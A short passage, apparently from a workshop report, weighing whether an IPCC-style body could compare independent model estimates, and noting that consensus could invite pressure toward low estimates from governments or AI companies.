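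Someone would then have to compare the results. The workshop participants considered a body like the IPCC, which brings together independent climate models, but noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have a similar interest in low estimates. A body that published only what everyone accepted could also remove the disagreements that make it useful to have several models.
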